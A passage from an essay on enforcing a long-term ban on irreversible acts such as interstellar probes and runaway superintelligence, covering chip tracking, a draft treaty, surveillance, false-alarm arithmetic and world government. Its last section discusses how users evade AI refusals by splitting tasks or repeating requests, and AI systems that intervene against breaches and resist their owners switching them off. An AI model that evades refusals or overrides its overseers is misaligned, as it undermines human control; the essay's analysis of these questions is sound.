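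Outsiders can learn a lot about data centres without secret intelligence. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of American data centres from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment. Satellite pictures can also expose false or outdated claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements did not match activity on the ground in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates.

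Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, but located the buildings holding only 15% of them. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government could surely do better. But satellites reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s.

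Preparations for a probe would vary just as widely in how easy they are to detect. A fast probe would need an enormous power supply, but the laboratory developing its 30-gram replicator would look like any other robotics laboratory. Slow probes need far less power, so an enforcement regime would mainly have to find the laboratory.

Someone who already has a transmitter needs almost no preparation to send a radio message. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* reports that satellites can find a ship that has switched off its tracking system by detecting the ship's radar. They might find an unregistered transmitter the same way, but by then the message would already have been sent. A regime would probably have to lock the most powerful transmitters and record where they pointed.

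The main evidence of a plan for permanent rule would be conversations among the people involved, for example about who would command the robots or what hidden instructions engineers would put into military AI. Outsiders would probably learn of the plan only if one of those people told them.

### Hiding it, or explaining it away

Burying a secret computing site makes it harder to see. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, judged undersea sites less likely than underground or disguised ones on land, partly because the ships needed to build and service them would attract attention.

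A cheat could also disguise its preparations as something innocent. Jordan Stone, whose estimates of the race for the Sun's energy appeared earlier, suggests that a company building a swarm of solar collectors could pose as an asteroid miner. It could make the collectors almost invisible by building them a few millimetres thick and keeping them edge-on to Earth, or it could work on the far side of the Sun. If people noticed the collectors, it could say they were powering the mine. Stone is only about 20% sure that anyone could manage this, and thinks it wouldn't work for long.

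Telescopes could defeat the first two tricks fairly cheaply. From the middle of the asteroid belt, Earth never appears more than about 22 degrees from the Sun, so a collector kept edge-on to Earth would face mostly away from the Sun and lose at least 63% of its power. A collector edge-on to both Earth and a second telescope elsewhere in the plane of the planets would catch almost no sunlight. The second telescope could also see the area behind the Sun that is hidden from Earth.

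The cover story is harder to deal with, because an honest mining company would build the same collectors. Inspectors would have to visit the factories and check whether their output was going into metal for sale or into more factories. If Stone is right that a swarm can become impossible to catch in about four years, those visits would have to begin when the company started, before anyone had reason to suspect it.

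For nuclear inspectors, checking what countries declare and finding what they hide are separate jobs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how countries declare the amount and location of their nuclear material, and inspectors then measure it and monitor the sites. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) list the most promising ways to verify nuclear disarmament without entering a site, including satellite images, environmental sampling over wide areas and monitoring a site's perimeter. A replicator laboratory might leave nothing for any of these methods to detect.

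### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagined what near-total monitoring would involve as a response to inventions that would let one person destroy a city or worse. Cheap replicators would pose a similar problem, since anyone with access to a launcher might send a probe.

In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI systems classify the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People can take the tag off only where other sensors are watching, which includes most indoor places. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until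 an investigation needs them, and other people and AI systems watch the officers.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. He also thinks technology may soon make the $140 price possible, so cost is unlikely to prevent such a system, but the calculation doesn't show that anyone could build it for that today.

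Bostrom doesn't recommend such surveillance outright. He notes that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and he leaves open whether the benefits outweigh such dangers. As a compromise, he considers building the system early but using only a little of it, because building it would take years and a new threat might give only hours or days of warning. He admits this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

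The Panopticon would also be a poor defence against governments and large companies, the most likely early offenders in a long reflection. A government that ran the tags would be unlikely to report its own probe. Bostrom says it is less clear how domestic surveillance could help when powerful states are the danger, and that stronger social control may have made past wars worse. For individuals, he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking key materials and monitoring work in particular laboratories.

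### Watching a few choke points

AI chips suit the narrower approach because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three firms make the fast memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced processors.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a full draft treaty from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty is based on counting chips, and an agreement like the one in *AI 2040* would need similar checks.

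The draft would regulate both the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system and the number of chips in one place. Parties would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed, and require approval for runs above 10^22. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared site. Governments would list these clusters within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. Monitors would track new chips from the factory until installation. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24.

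On-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve in writing each permitted run above the lower limit. A technical body would coordinate the checks, and both governments would keep monitoring with their own intelligence services. If credible information pointed to a secret site, any party could request a challenge inspection, an idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The country concerned would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year.

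An executive council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory, which is a serious weakness. A refusal would look suspicious, but it wouldn't settle whether the suspicion was justified.

Parties could act on credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was building superintelligence or about to start. They would treat any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build it. They would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. As a last resort they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb the hardware. A government that did this would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the council would review its action.

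Scher and colleagues admit many drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry would bear heavy costs. Governments could abuse the central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, although the team thinks letting perhaps one to ten people control a superintelligence would be more dangerous. The treaty also lacked political will when they wrote it. Because existing chips would remain in use, a country that broke the agreement might build a superintelligence before others could intervene.

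Better methods would make the limits less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 100 in a little over four years. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. They therefore propose banning research that makes AI more capable or more efficient to train, and checking on researchers through interviews and employment records. The top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, but a restraint regime might have to monitor their successors for centuries.

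The draft also assumed that running the AI systems of August 2025 would not bring superintelligence much closer. This matters because Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new system than to check what an existing one is doing. The assumption looks weaker at the end of 2026, when AI does a growing share of the research at leading companies.

AI chips typically last only a few years, so any secret stockpile would eventually wear out if monitors accounted for every new chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips would keep working even if dangerous projects needed far fewer of them, whereas searching for hidden sites would stop working sooner. A long reflection would therefore benefit greatly from starting to track chips early. Monitors can't yet do the same for replicators, because nobody knows which parts one would need.

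### A hundred false alarms

Suppose a regime screens 10,000 sites, one of which is preparing a breach. Its sensors flag 99% of sites that are preparing a breach and 1% of those that aren't. They will probably flag the one preparing a breach, but they will also flag about 100 others, so each flagged site has only about a 1% chance of being the one.

More checks help a lot if they are independent. A flag is 99 times as likely at a guilty site as at an innocent one, so each flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 101 after the first flag. The table shows what happens if every check is as accurate as the first.

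| Independent checks failed | Innocent sites still under suspicion | Chance that a suspected site is guilty | Chance that the real breach has slipped through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 1 | 49% | 2% |
| Three | 0.01 on average | 99% | 3% |

Checks that respond to the same thing are not independent. An aluminium smelter uses as much power as some very large data centres, so a thermal picture and an electricity meter would both flag it. If half the innocent sites that failed the first check also failed the second for such reasons, 50 innocent sites would remain, and a site that failed both would have only about a 2% chance of being guilty. An inspector inside a smelter would see at once whether it was full of computers. This is why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining satellite pictures and public information with inspections of suspect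 sites.

But inspections might be too slow to catch a project such as Stone's swarm. If all 101 flagged sites were in one country, the draft treaty's limit of 20 inspections a year would spread them over about five years, and inspectors would have only about a one in five chance of reaching the site with the secret project in the first year.

Watching fewer places reduces the number of false alarms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. If one of them was being used for secret preparations, the same sensors would wrongly flag about five others, and each flagged site would have a one in six chance of being the right one.

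Watching everyone makes the problem far worse. Suppose 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting a breach. With the same error rates, the Panopticon would flag 990 of them and 80 million innocent people. Bostrom expects that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. To meet even that ratio, the system could wrongly flag at most about one innocent person in 80,000.

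All this assumes there is a breach to find. If someone prepares a breach only once a century and the regime screens all 10,000 sites every year, inspectors will investigate about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. Inspectors who go their whole careers without finding a breach may become less thorough.

The regime should probably still accept more false alarms, since the effects of a missed breach could be permanent. Suppose more sensitive settings caught 99.9% of guilty sites but flagged 5% of innocent ones. Inspectors would have to visit 500 innocent sites instead of 100, but the chance of missing the breach at this stage would fall from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. This makes sense only if a flag leads to a visit, because either setting would be disastrous if flags led straight to air strikes.

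### Reporting a breach and nothing else

Bostrom suggests using "structured transparency" to limit what the watchers can learn. Several independent parties would each have to give permission before the system could run, and decision-makers would receive only the facts they needed for a given decision, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks cryptography and machine learning might make this possible, but says its likelihood in practice is a separate question.

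Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at the gates of certain factories could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, without going inside the factory. A similar approach could work for AI. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than running a finished system did. Inspectors could therefore prevent most training by fitting slow cables, without reading anyone's data.

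Interstellar launches might be even easier to police this way. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a craft needs about 42 kilometres per second to leave the solar system, whereas a probe at 0.1c travels at 30,000. Ordinary traffic between planets would never need to go nearly that fast. A sealed meter on each launcher could raise an alarm above, say, 1,000 kilometres per second and otherwise reveal nothing about cargoes or customers. The meters would not detect a launcher built in secret.

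This approach works best when a breach has a clear physical sign that a machine can test for. A meter could not detect a plan for permanent rule, because that would take software that interprets conversations, and such software could easily search for other things too.

Distrust between governments is another obstacle. Inspectors under the draft treaty would have to protect secrets and could not take data away from training sites, but the technical body would have to give the United States and China all the data it collected, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues are probably right that both countries will insist on doing their own analysis. A government that suspects its rival of cheating will want the raw data, including the parts that structured transparency is meant to hide. The two sides might accept less data if each could take apart the other's meters.

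### Room to disagree

Even monitoring that found every breach could harm the reflection. Bostrom worries that people who feel everything they say is on record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". That would reduce freedom and variety, and make the reflection's conclusions less reliable.

The effect would probably fall mostly on opponents of the ban. Someone who says publicly that waiting is a terrible mistake is more likely to launch a probe than someone who supports the ban, so software that looked for likely offenders would learn to flag that opinion. Nearly all the people it flagged would be innocent, as the false-alarm calculations show. If supporters of early settlement then kept quiet, everyone else might conclude after a few centuries that nobody had a good case for it.

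Watching chips and launchers mostly avoids this, because a meter measures speed regardless of what the owner believes. The draft treaty's research ban does not, because it would stop people from publishing, teaching or encouraging banned work, and some of that work could bear on questions that matter for the reflection, such as how to build AI advisers that reason better about ethics. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and want the ban to be as narrow as possible. But researchers who weren't sure what it covered would probably avoid some permitted work too.

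A defender could fairly reply that the law has kept nuclear weapon designs secret by default since 1946, and Americans have still argued freely about the weapons. Most of the moral argument does not depend on the designs. But the staff of *The Progressive* disagreed, and the government dropped its case over their hydrogen bomb article before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was constitutional.

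Heavy surveillance might also deprive a regime of its best informants. The draft would offer whistleblowers anonymous channels and asylum, and would cancel contracts that forbid them to speak. People who assumed their government could hear everything would be much less likely to use those channels, and a frightened insider might be the only source of warning about a plan to seize permanent power.

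## A single world authority or agreement among several powers

If inspectors find a launcher under construction, someone must be able to stop the builders, even if they are a nuclear-armed government. Whether this requires a single world authority depends on how much that authority would have to control.

### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that a singleton's highest decision-making agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

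A singleton could take many forms, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It might not even have a central office. Bostrom describes a moral code whose followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people followed it and could catch cheats, everyone else would have a selfish reason to join. A treaty whose members reliably punished violations and refused to trade with outsiders might spread the same way. If it coordinated the world tightly enough, it would be a singleton even if every government kept its own army.

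A singleton also doesn't have to be uniform. It could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, and a machine might enforce a few background conditions without people noticing it much. But a world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach.

Enforcing a narrow ban on irreversible acts would require an authority nearly as strong as a singleton, but with a much smaller remit. Anyone strong enough to overthrow the authority could also launch a probe, so it would have to stop any group from becoming that strong. It would not need to set taxes or draw borders, although limiting each group's share of the Sun's energy would come close to dividing territory.

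### When people could choose their future

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* approaches the same problem through the idea of an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi, too, uses the spread of farming as an example, since early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers but tended to win fights over territory. Assadi names three conditions that might prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

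A world government could form voluntarily if leaders gradually handed power to international bodies. At present these bodies can't use force against countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it believes are building weapons. A new ideology might also unite the world. Someone in the year 600 guessing who would rule the Middle East would probably have considered the Persians and the Byzantines and missed the rise of Islam. Bostrom adds that a catastrophe might speed the formation of a world government, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

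The other route to a single world authority is conquest. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country with 15% today, roughly the share of the United States or China, to 95%. Even without such growth, conquest might be possible if one nuclear power alone learned to block missiles.

Several powers could also coordinate without a government above them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They did all the monitoring themselves. Governments have a harder time, partly because they can't always prove how strong they are without revealing secrets, and partly because they can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60%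 chance of winning a war between them, and divide the disputed resources accordingly. The stronger country may then use its new resources to demand more.

Assadi discusses several remedies, including deposits that cheaters would forfeit and "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. But rivals might sabotage a shared machine. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write innocent-looking software that would secretly miscount nuclear warheads during disarmament. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material would pass as a warhead.

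Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

This assumes that competition would certainly decide the future if all three conditions were missing, and it leaves out extinction and AI takeover. Someone who gives each factor a 70% chance must accept at least a 34% chance of an evolutionary future. With three equal factors, each would have to be under 37% for the bound to fall below 5%.

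A strong defensive advantage would do little to enforce restraint during a long reflection. It would let a community keep its own way of life whatever its neighbours did, as the most isolated Andaman islanders could before ships reached them. But it would not stop a neighbour from launching a probe, and it would make any settlement the probe founded harder to dislodge. If defensive advantage is left out of the calculation, the same 70% estimates give a 49% chance that neither a world government nor strong coordination exists to enforce restraint.

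The reflection is less demanding in its duration. Assadi points out that a world government could last a million years and still leave most of the future to competition. But a million years would be enough for the longest reflection anyone has proposed.

### Four ways to organise restraint

The table compares four arrangements under a narrow ban. The times are rough guesses.

| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Speed of response | What one failure does | What checks abuse |
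|---|---|---|---|---|
| World state | Everyone, unless there are independent colonies | Hours | Exposes everyone to the same mistake or tyrant | Only its own institutions |
| Federation with limited powers | All members, including colonies that join | Hours to decide, months to reach Mars | One member may break away while the others stay | Courts and member governments |
| Treaty among a few great powers | The parties and anyone they can pressure | Days, or never if one party blocks action | A party's breach probably ends the treaty | The parties watch each other, but outsiders have little say |
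| Mutual deterrence | Powers that have something to lose | Depends on when rivals find out | May start a race | Each power limits the others |

A world state would be quickest and cover the most people, but, as Bostrom says, everything would depend on one government. A badly run country may lose people to its neighbours, copy their technology or fall behind and have to reform. None of this could correct a bad world state, which would have no neighbours. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable.

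Permanent rule by one group is already on the list of forbidden acts, so the capture of a world state would itself be a breach. This allows a rough comparison. Suppose that without a world state each of N powers has an annual chance b of committing a breach. Under a world state, let r be the remaining annual chance of a breach by anyone else, and c the chance that a group captures the state for good. If all these outcomes are equally bad, the world state is safer when:

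c + r < N × b

With five powers and b at one in 10,000, the chance of a breach over 1,000 years is 39%. For a world state with r at one in 10,000, it is 26% if c is one in 5,000 and 67% if c is one in 1,000. National governments have fallen to dictators far more often than once in 1,000 years. Most of those dictatorships ended, but often with outside help, which a world state would not have.

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, proposes a federation that would handle only problems countries could not solve themselves. He argues that federations can expand, as the United States did from thirteen states to fifty, and that space colonies should join from the day they are founded. He doesn't see the size of the solar system as an obstacle, because a message takes at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and five hours to reach Pluto, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787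 might have taken weeks.

This argument is good for making laws but weaker for enforcing them, because officers would still need months to reach Mars. The federation would have to station them there in advance, among settlers who might outnumber them. The argument also does not extend beyond the solar system, since a message to the nearest star takes more than four years, but a ban on interstellar launches would keep people inside the solar system.

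Crawford says the American federation has had only one war of secession and that none of its states has lapsed into totalitarian rule, though he admits that autocracy is still possible there. That is a good record for keeping the peace, but a restraint regime would need a better one, because a breakaway member with a launcher would need only a few hours to break the restraint, and the Civil War lasted four years.

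Daniel Deudney doubts that a free world government could survive the settlement of the solar system. He thinks independent colonies would threaten Earth, and fear of them would push the government towards tyranny. Crawford replies that colonies inside the federation would pose no such threat. Deudney has told Crawford that he wants to postpone expansion for "at least the next several centuries", not forever, which would give humanity much the same pause as a long reflection.

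The political obstacle is more basic, because humanity does not feel that it is one people. The international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau observed that the American colonists already had that feeling before they wrote their constitution. Crawford hopes that exploring space will encourage this feeling in humanity as a whole. He expects world and interplanetary government to develop over roughly the rest of this century, which may be too slow if AI makes fast probes possible sooner.

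A treaty among a few great powers would be easier to start because those powers own most of the hardware. The United States alone accounted for more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025 (Barentine and Venkatesan 2026, *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*). Haqq-Misra describes a precedent in Antarctica, where the countries then exploring the continent made a treaty outside the United Nations, without giving up sovereignty to a new authority, and later admitted others that did research there. By contrast, the Moon Agreement, which called for an international regime to share out lunar resources, has seventeen parties, and none of them can launch a spacecraft.

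The fewer countries join an agreement, the more places remain outside it from which to launch. Haqq-Misra thinks a company is unlikely to move to a country that never ratified the space treaties, because of the political consequences. The great powers could probably stop such a launch with sanctions or force. Stopping one another would be much harder, as the American and Chinese vetoes over inspections in the draft treaty on superintelligence suggest. The agreement in *AI 2040* would also depend on both countries continuing to want it.

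Mutual deterrence needs no negotiations, and nobody can seize control of it. But each power would have to decide alone which preparations justified an attack, so a large solar farm in space might start a war. Deterrence also fails against people who plan to move beyond its reach, and against anyone who expects to keep the gains from cheating. It would work better as a way to enforce a treaty, which could at least define a breach.

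### Space law without a police force

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty shows how a ban on interstellar launches might fare. Barentine and Venkatesan call it a weak instrument with no real means of enforcement and no definitive way to settle disputes. It relies on goodwill, though they still consider it the best option so far. Seventy countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for lunar missions promoted by the United States, but the accords are not binding and create no enforcement body, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). China and Russia have a rival framework for their own lunar programme.

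Even modest rules depend on governments choosing to follow them. In December 2026, Russia told the United Nations that it would stop reporting its military satellites, in violation of a fifty-year-old agreement (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*). A restraint regime would require governments to do far more than report their satellites. Some countries have also deployed weapons in space, and experts want the 1967 Outer Space Treaty updated, according to PBS News' *Some nations have deployed space weapons. Here's what issues are worrying experts* (2026).

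Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, argued that activity in space was outpacing its rules. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue. But big hurdles loom* (2026), Sandler said that the treaty requires governments to show "due regard" for one another's craft, but nobody has defined the phrase. Sandler thinks a new treaty is out of reach and proposes an annual conference of the existing treaty's parties, like the one on climate change. A UN committee already agrees on many things, but its conclusions are not binding, whereas the conference could settle what the treaty means. Sandler calls the chance of such a conference within a year "vanishingly slim". The UN committee is also discussing the use of space resources, and held the first of six planned meetings on 24 September (Ünüvar 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*).

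The parties to a conference of this kind could help a long reflection by agreeing that none of them may authorise a craft bound for another star without the consent of the rest. This would not need a new treaty, since governments already have to authorise their companies' activities in space. Enforcement against a government that ignored the agreement would still depend on the other great powers.

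### Clauses that wait for a trigger

MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, wants to put such rules into space law before anyone has a reason to oppose them. An alternative version of his clause on travel beyond the solar system would allow only journeys that inspectors had verified were for science and not for acquiring resources. Within the solar system, countries could ban private ownership of certain kinds or quantities of resources, require multilateral approval before anyone used them, or rely on norms.

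Some of these restrictions could be "if-then" agreements, triggered when the space economy reaches MacAskill's 1% threshold or when an intelligence explosion begins, with AI rapidly improving AI. A government that doubts either will happen would expect to give up little by signing. MacAskill thinks the interstellar clause might meet little resistance because negotiators consider very rapid expansion into space so unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

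80,000 Hours' *Space governance* gives another reason for optimism. Any one country is less likely than humanity as a whole to survive into the distant future, so its government should care less about gains that far away. It may therefore vote for whatever suits everyone, to appear cooperative. According to the profile, though, this may not hold in practice.

Countries may easily break a promise that requires little of them when they make it. By the time the clause mattered, the countries closest to building a probe would gain the most by withdrawing. A written rule would still give the others clear grounds for sanctions.

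Someone must also decide whether a trigger has been met. The country that started an intelligence explosion would have reason to deny it, and governments have no agreed way to measure one. The size of the space economy is easier to measure, unless companies hide their factories. An exception for scientific missions would require inspectors to open the cargo, since a 30-gram replicator could fit inside a research probe.

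The expiry dates that MacAskill favours could also cause a ban to lapse. A ban that had to be renewed every 20 years, an interval he suggests, would need about fifty renewals in a 1,000-year reflection. If each renewal had a 99% chance of passing, the ban would have a 61% chance of surviving all of them. If each had a 99.8% chance, the ban's chance would be about 90%. Letting the ban continue until a supermajority ended it would avoid this problem but make a bad ban harder to remove.

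### A world government that nobody chose

A world government might also form without a treaty, a vote or a war. MacAskill argues that if AI improved itself quickly enough, a country, company or group of countries that controlled the first superintelligence could "organically evolve" into a world government.

The project's staff would have to decide whose instructions the AI system followed. The most obvious choice would be the project's own board, which would also interpret any constitution the staff gave the AI and approve changes to it. The AI's work might soon make up more than 99% of the economy, so the board could end up controlling the world without conquering it. The board would also decide whether to give power back, for instance by publishing the system or handing it to elected leaders.

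The argument depends on one project getting far ahead. Assadi points out that several countries might grow very fast at nearly the same time, which would leave none of them dominant. Goldstein and Salib think that if a single private company owned all the AI labour, voters in a democracy could easily seize its assets or regulate it heavily. This is plausible as long as the government doesn't rely on the company's AI to run its police and army. This prospect would reassure foreigners much less, because seizing the company would give its power to one national government.

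Such a project could enforce a ban on probes very effectively. But whoever won the race would lead it, and they might not want a long reflection. The project's design could therefore matter more to restraint than any space treaty. MacAskill prefers a multilateral project, or a single country with power spread widely inside it. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have some leverage because they supply essential parts of the chip industry that would take time to replace. MacAskill admits that a joint project with China looks extremely infeasible politically, but notes that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners after several wars.

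### Why a plural society might refuse

Goldstein and Salib doubt that people in a free society would agree to a dominant authority. They are responding to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, whose argument that AGI could lock in a set of values assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power.

1. No institution in history has had that much power.
2. Liberal democracies use regular elections, separate branches of government and individual rights to stop anyone from getting it.
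3. These protections are a promise to people with different values that no group will permanently dominate the rest.
4. A broad range of those people would therefore have no clear reason to accept a dominant institution.

One proposal is a bargain in which every group gets part of what it wants and AI systems enforce the terms. One objection is that contracts, elections and legislation already offer commitments of varying strength and length, so it is unclear why anyone would want one that was nearly unbreakable.

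The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is about consent. It gives a good reason to expect that voters would reject a world state, but it doesn't rule out one arising through conquest or the unplanned route that MacAskill describes. It also concerns groups within a democracy, whereas rival governments have never made each other any such promise.

The best reply is that restraint doesn't require a bargain over values. Groups that disagree about everything else all have an interest in stopping any one of them from claiming the stars first, and a ban on launches protects them all from being permanently dominated. Such a ban resembles the rules that Goldstein and Salib would not let ordinary majorities change. Ordinary commitments would be too weak because a court can award damages for a broken contract but could not bring back a fast probe.

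Even an authority that forbade only four acts would need enough force to stop the United States or China, and anyone who could destroy a superpower's launcher could probably threaten its cities too. Governments might keep the weapons and give the common body only the right to decide when to use them. If there were only two great powers, using that right against either would mean war between equals, whereas if there were five equal powers, four could act against one.

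That balance would not last by itself. If one of the five grew by 3% a year and the others by 2%, it would outweigh the other four combined after about 142 years. If AI raised those rates to 150% and 100%, it would do so in a little over six years. The members would therefore have to limit each other's share of total power as well as their launches, perhaps through taxes or caps on energy. Those limits would bring the common body much closer to the second of Bostrom's two powers, and so to a full singleton.

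## Building the restraint into AI systems

A common body strong enough to stop a superpower would frighten the countries it protected. A weaker one might do if the machines themselves refused the forbidden work. If nobody can build a fast probe or replace an army without advanced AI, then AI systems that won't take part would enforce the ban wherever people used them, with no police force at all. This depends on three premises:

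1. The forbidden projects need advanced AI, because people could not do the work alone.
2. Every AI system capable of the work has the restraint built in.
3. The restraint holds even when users disguise the project, keep asking or tamper with the system.

Machines that could refuse would also restore an old check on tyrants, who have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey.

Premise 1 fails for signals to extraterrestrials, because anyone with a powerful transmitter can send one without AI help. The premise is much more plausible for the other three acts on the narrow list. An uncorrectable superintelligence is itself advanced AI, permanent rule by one group would rely on AI soldiers and officials, and nobody today knows how to build a replicator for a probe.

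### Refusing, obeying the law and intervening

AI companies already train their systems to refuse some requests. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes a few absolute prohibitions, one of which forbids Claude from helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy, even if Anthropic asks. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, ruled out using them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life, but neither company's document mentions interstellar probes.

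Claude's absolute prohibitions limit what Claude does but do not require it to prevent other people from doing the same things. Claude can always comply with all of them by doing nothing, so they can never conflict. But a refusal does not stop a prohibited project if the user can turn to another system.

Users can also divide a project into harmless-looking pieces. An engineer could ask for a better magnet, a lighter robot arm and a more efficient solar collector without mentioning that they are for a probe. Users can also repeat a request until the system agrees. If a system wrongly agrees once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success. A script that asked a million times would have the same chance against a system that failed once in a million. A company that runs the model on its own computers can limit repeated attempts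 by noticing thousands of refused requests and closing the account.

A more ambitious approach is to have AI systems obey the law in general. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should serve their users loyally but refuse to do anything illegal for them. They call loyal agents that would break the law "AI henchmen" and fear that a government staffed by such agents would be much more prone to tyranny. Legal immunity often keeps courts from punishing officials afterwards, so it is more important to prevent the abuse in advance.

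Older proposals would have translated particular laws into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current systems can read laws in ordinary language and look up changes, and future ones could consult a lawyer in hard cases. Their proposal would also give AI agents legal duties. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this the proposal's central innovation, because an agent could have duties without the full rights of a legal person.

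Law-following AI would enforce a ban on launches only where the ban was law. Under the Outer Space Treaty, governments must authorise what their companies do in space, so a law-following system should refuse to help a company launch a probe in secret. But the governments most able to break a long reflection also write the laws, and if a government had authorised the launch, the system might have no legal reason to refuse.

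Treaties could bind those governments. Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose that governments deploy AI agents that follow instructions unless that would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would write out its reasoning. It would look for clauses that its goal or plan might violate and consider how each could reasonably be read. If the text was unclear, it would consult other international law or the rulings of an arbitration body. It would then estimate the chance that the action was a breach, and refuse if it exceeded a level the parties had agreed to accept.

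That level would have to be extremely low for an irreversible act. If the limit were 5%, twenty independent decisions at that limit would carry a 64% chance of at least one breach. That could be acceptable for an ordinary trade agreement, but not for a ban on probes. A treaty might set a strict limit for launchers and replicators and a looser one for everything else, so that agents didn't refuse too much ordinary engineering work.

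The proposal covers only agents that governments deploy. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave private companies for later work, and they acknowledge that a government might get around a narrow treaty by giving the task to agents in another department. A restraint regime would have to cover every capable agent in a country, including those that companies deploy.

Finally, an AI system might intervene against a breach by alerting inspectors, cutting off power or disabling a launcher. This could work even against people who used no AI themselves, but mistakes would do more harm than wrongly refusing a request. Shutting down a power station by mistake, for example, could kill people. The system would also need access to the equipment it was guarding and would have to be able to stop its owner from switching it off.

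### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026) is the most developed plan for AI that intervenes. It expands a passing suggestion in the space supplement to *AI 2040*. The title comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that protects people and their property, enforces contracts and does little else.

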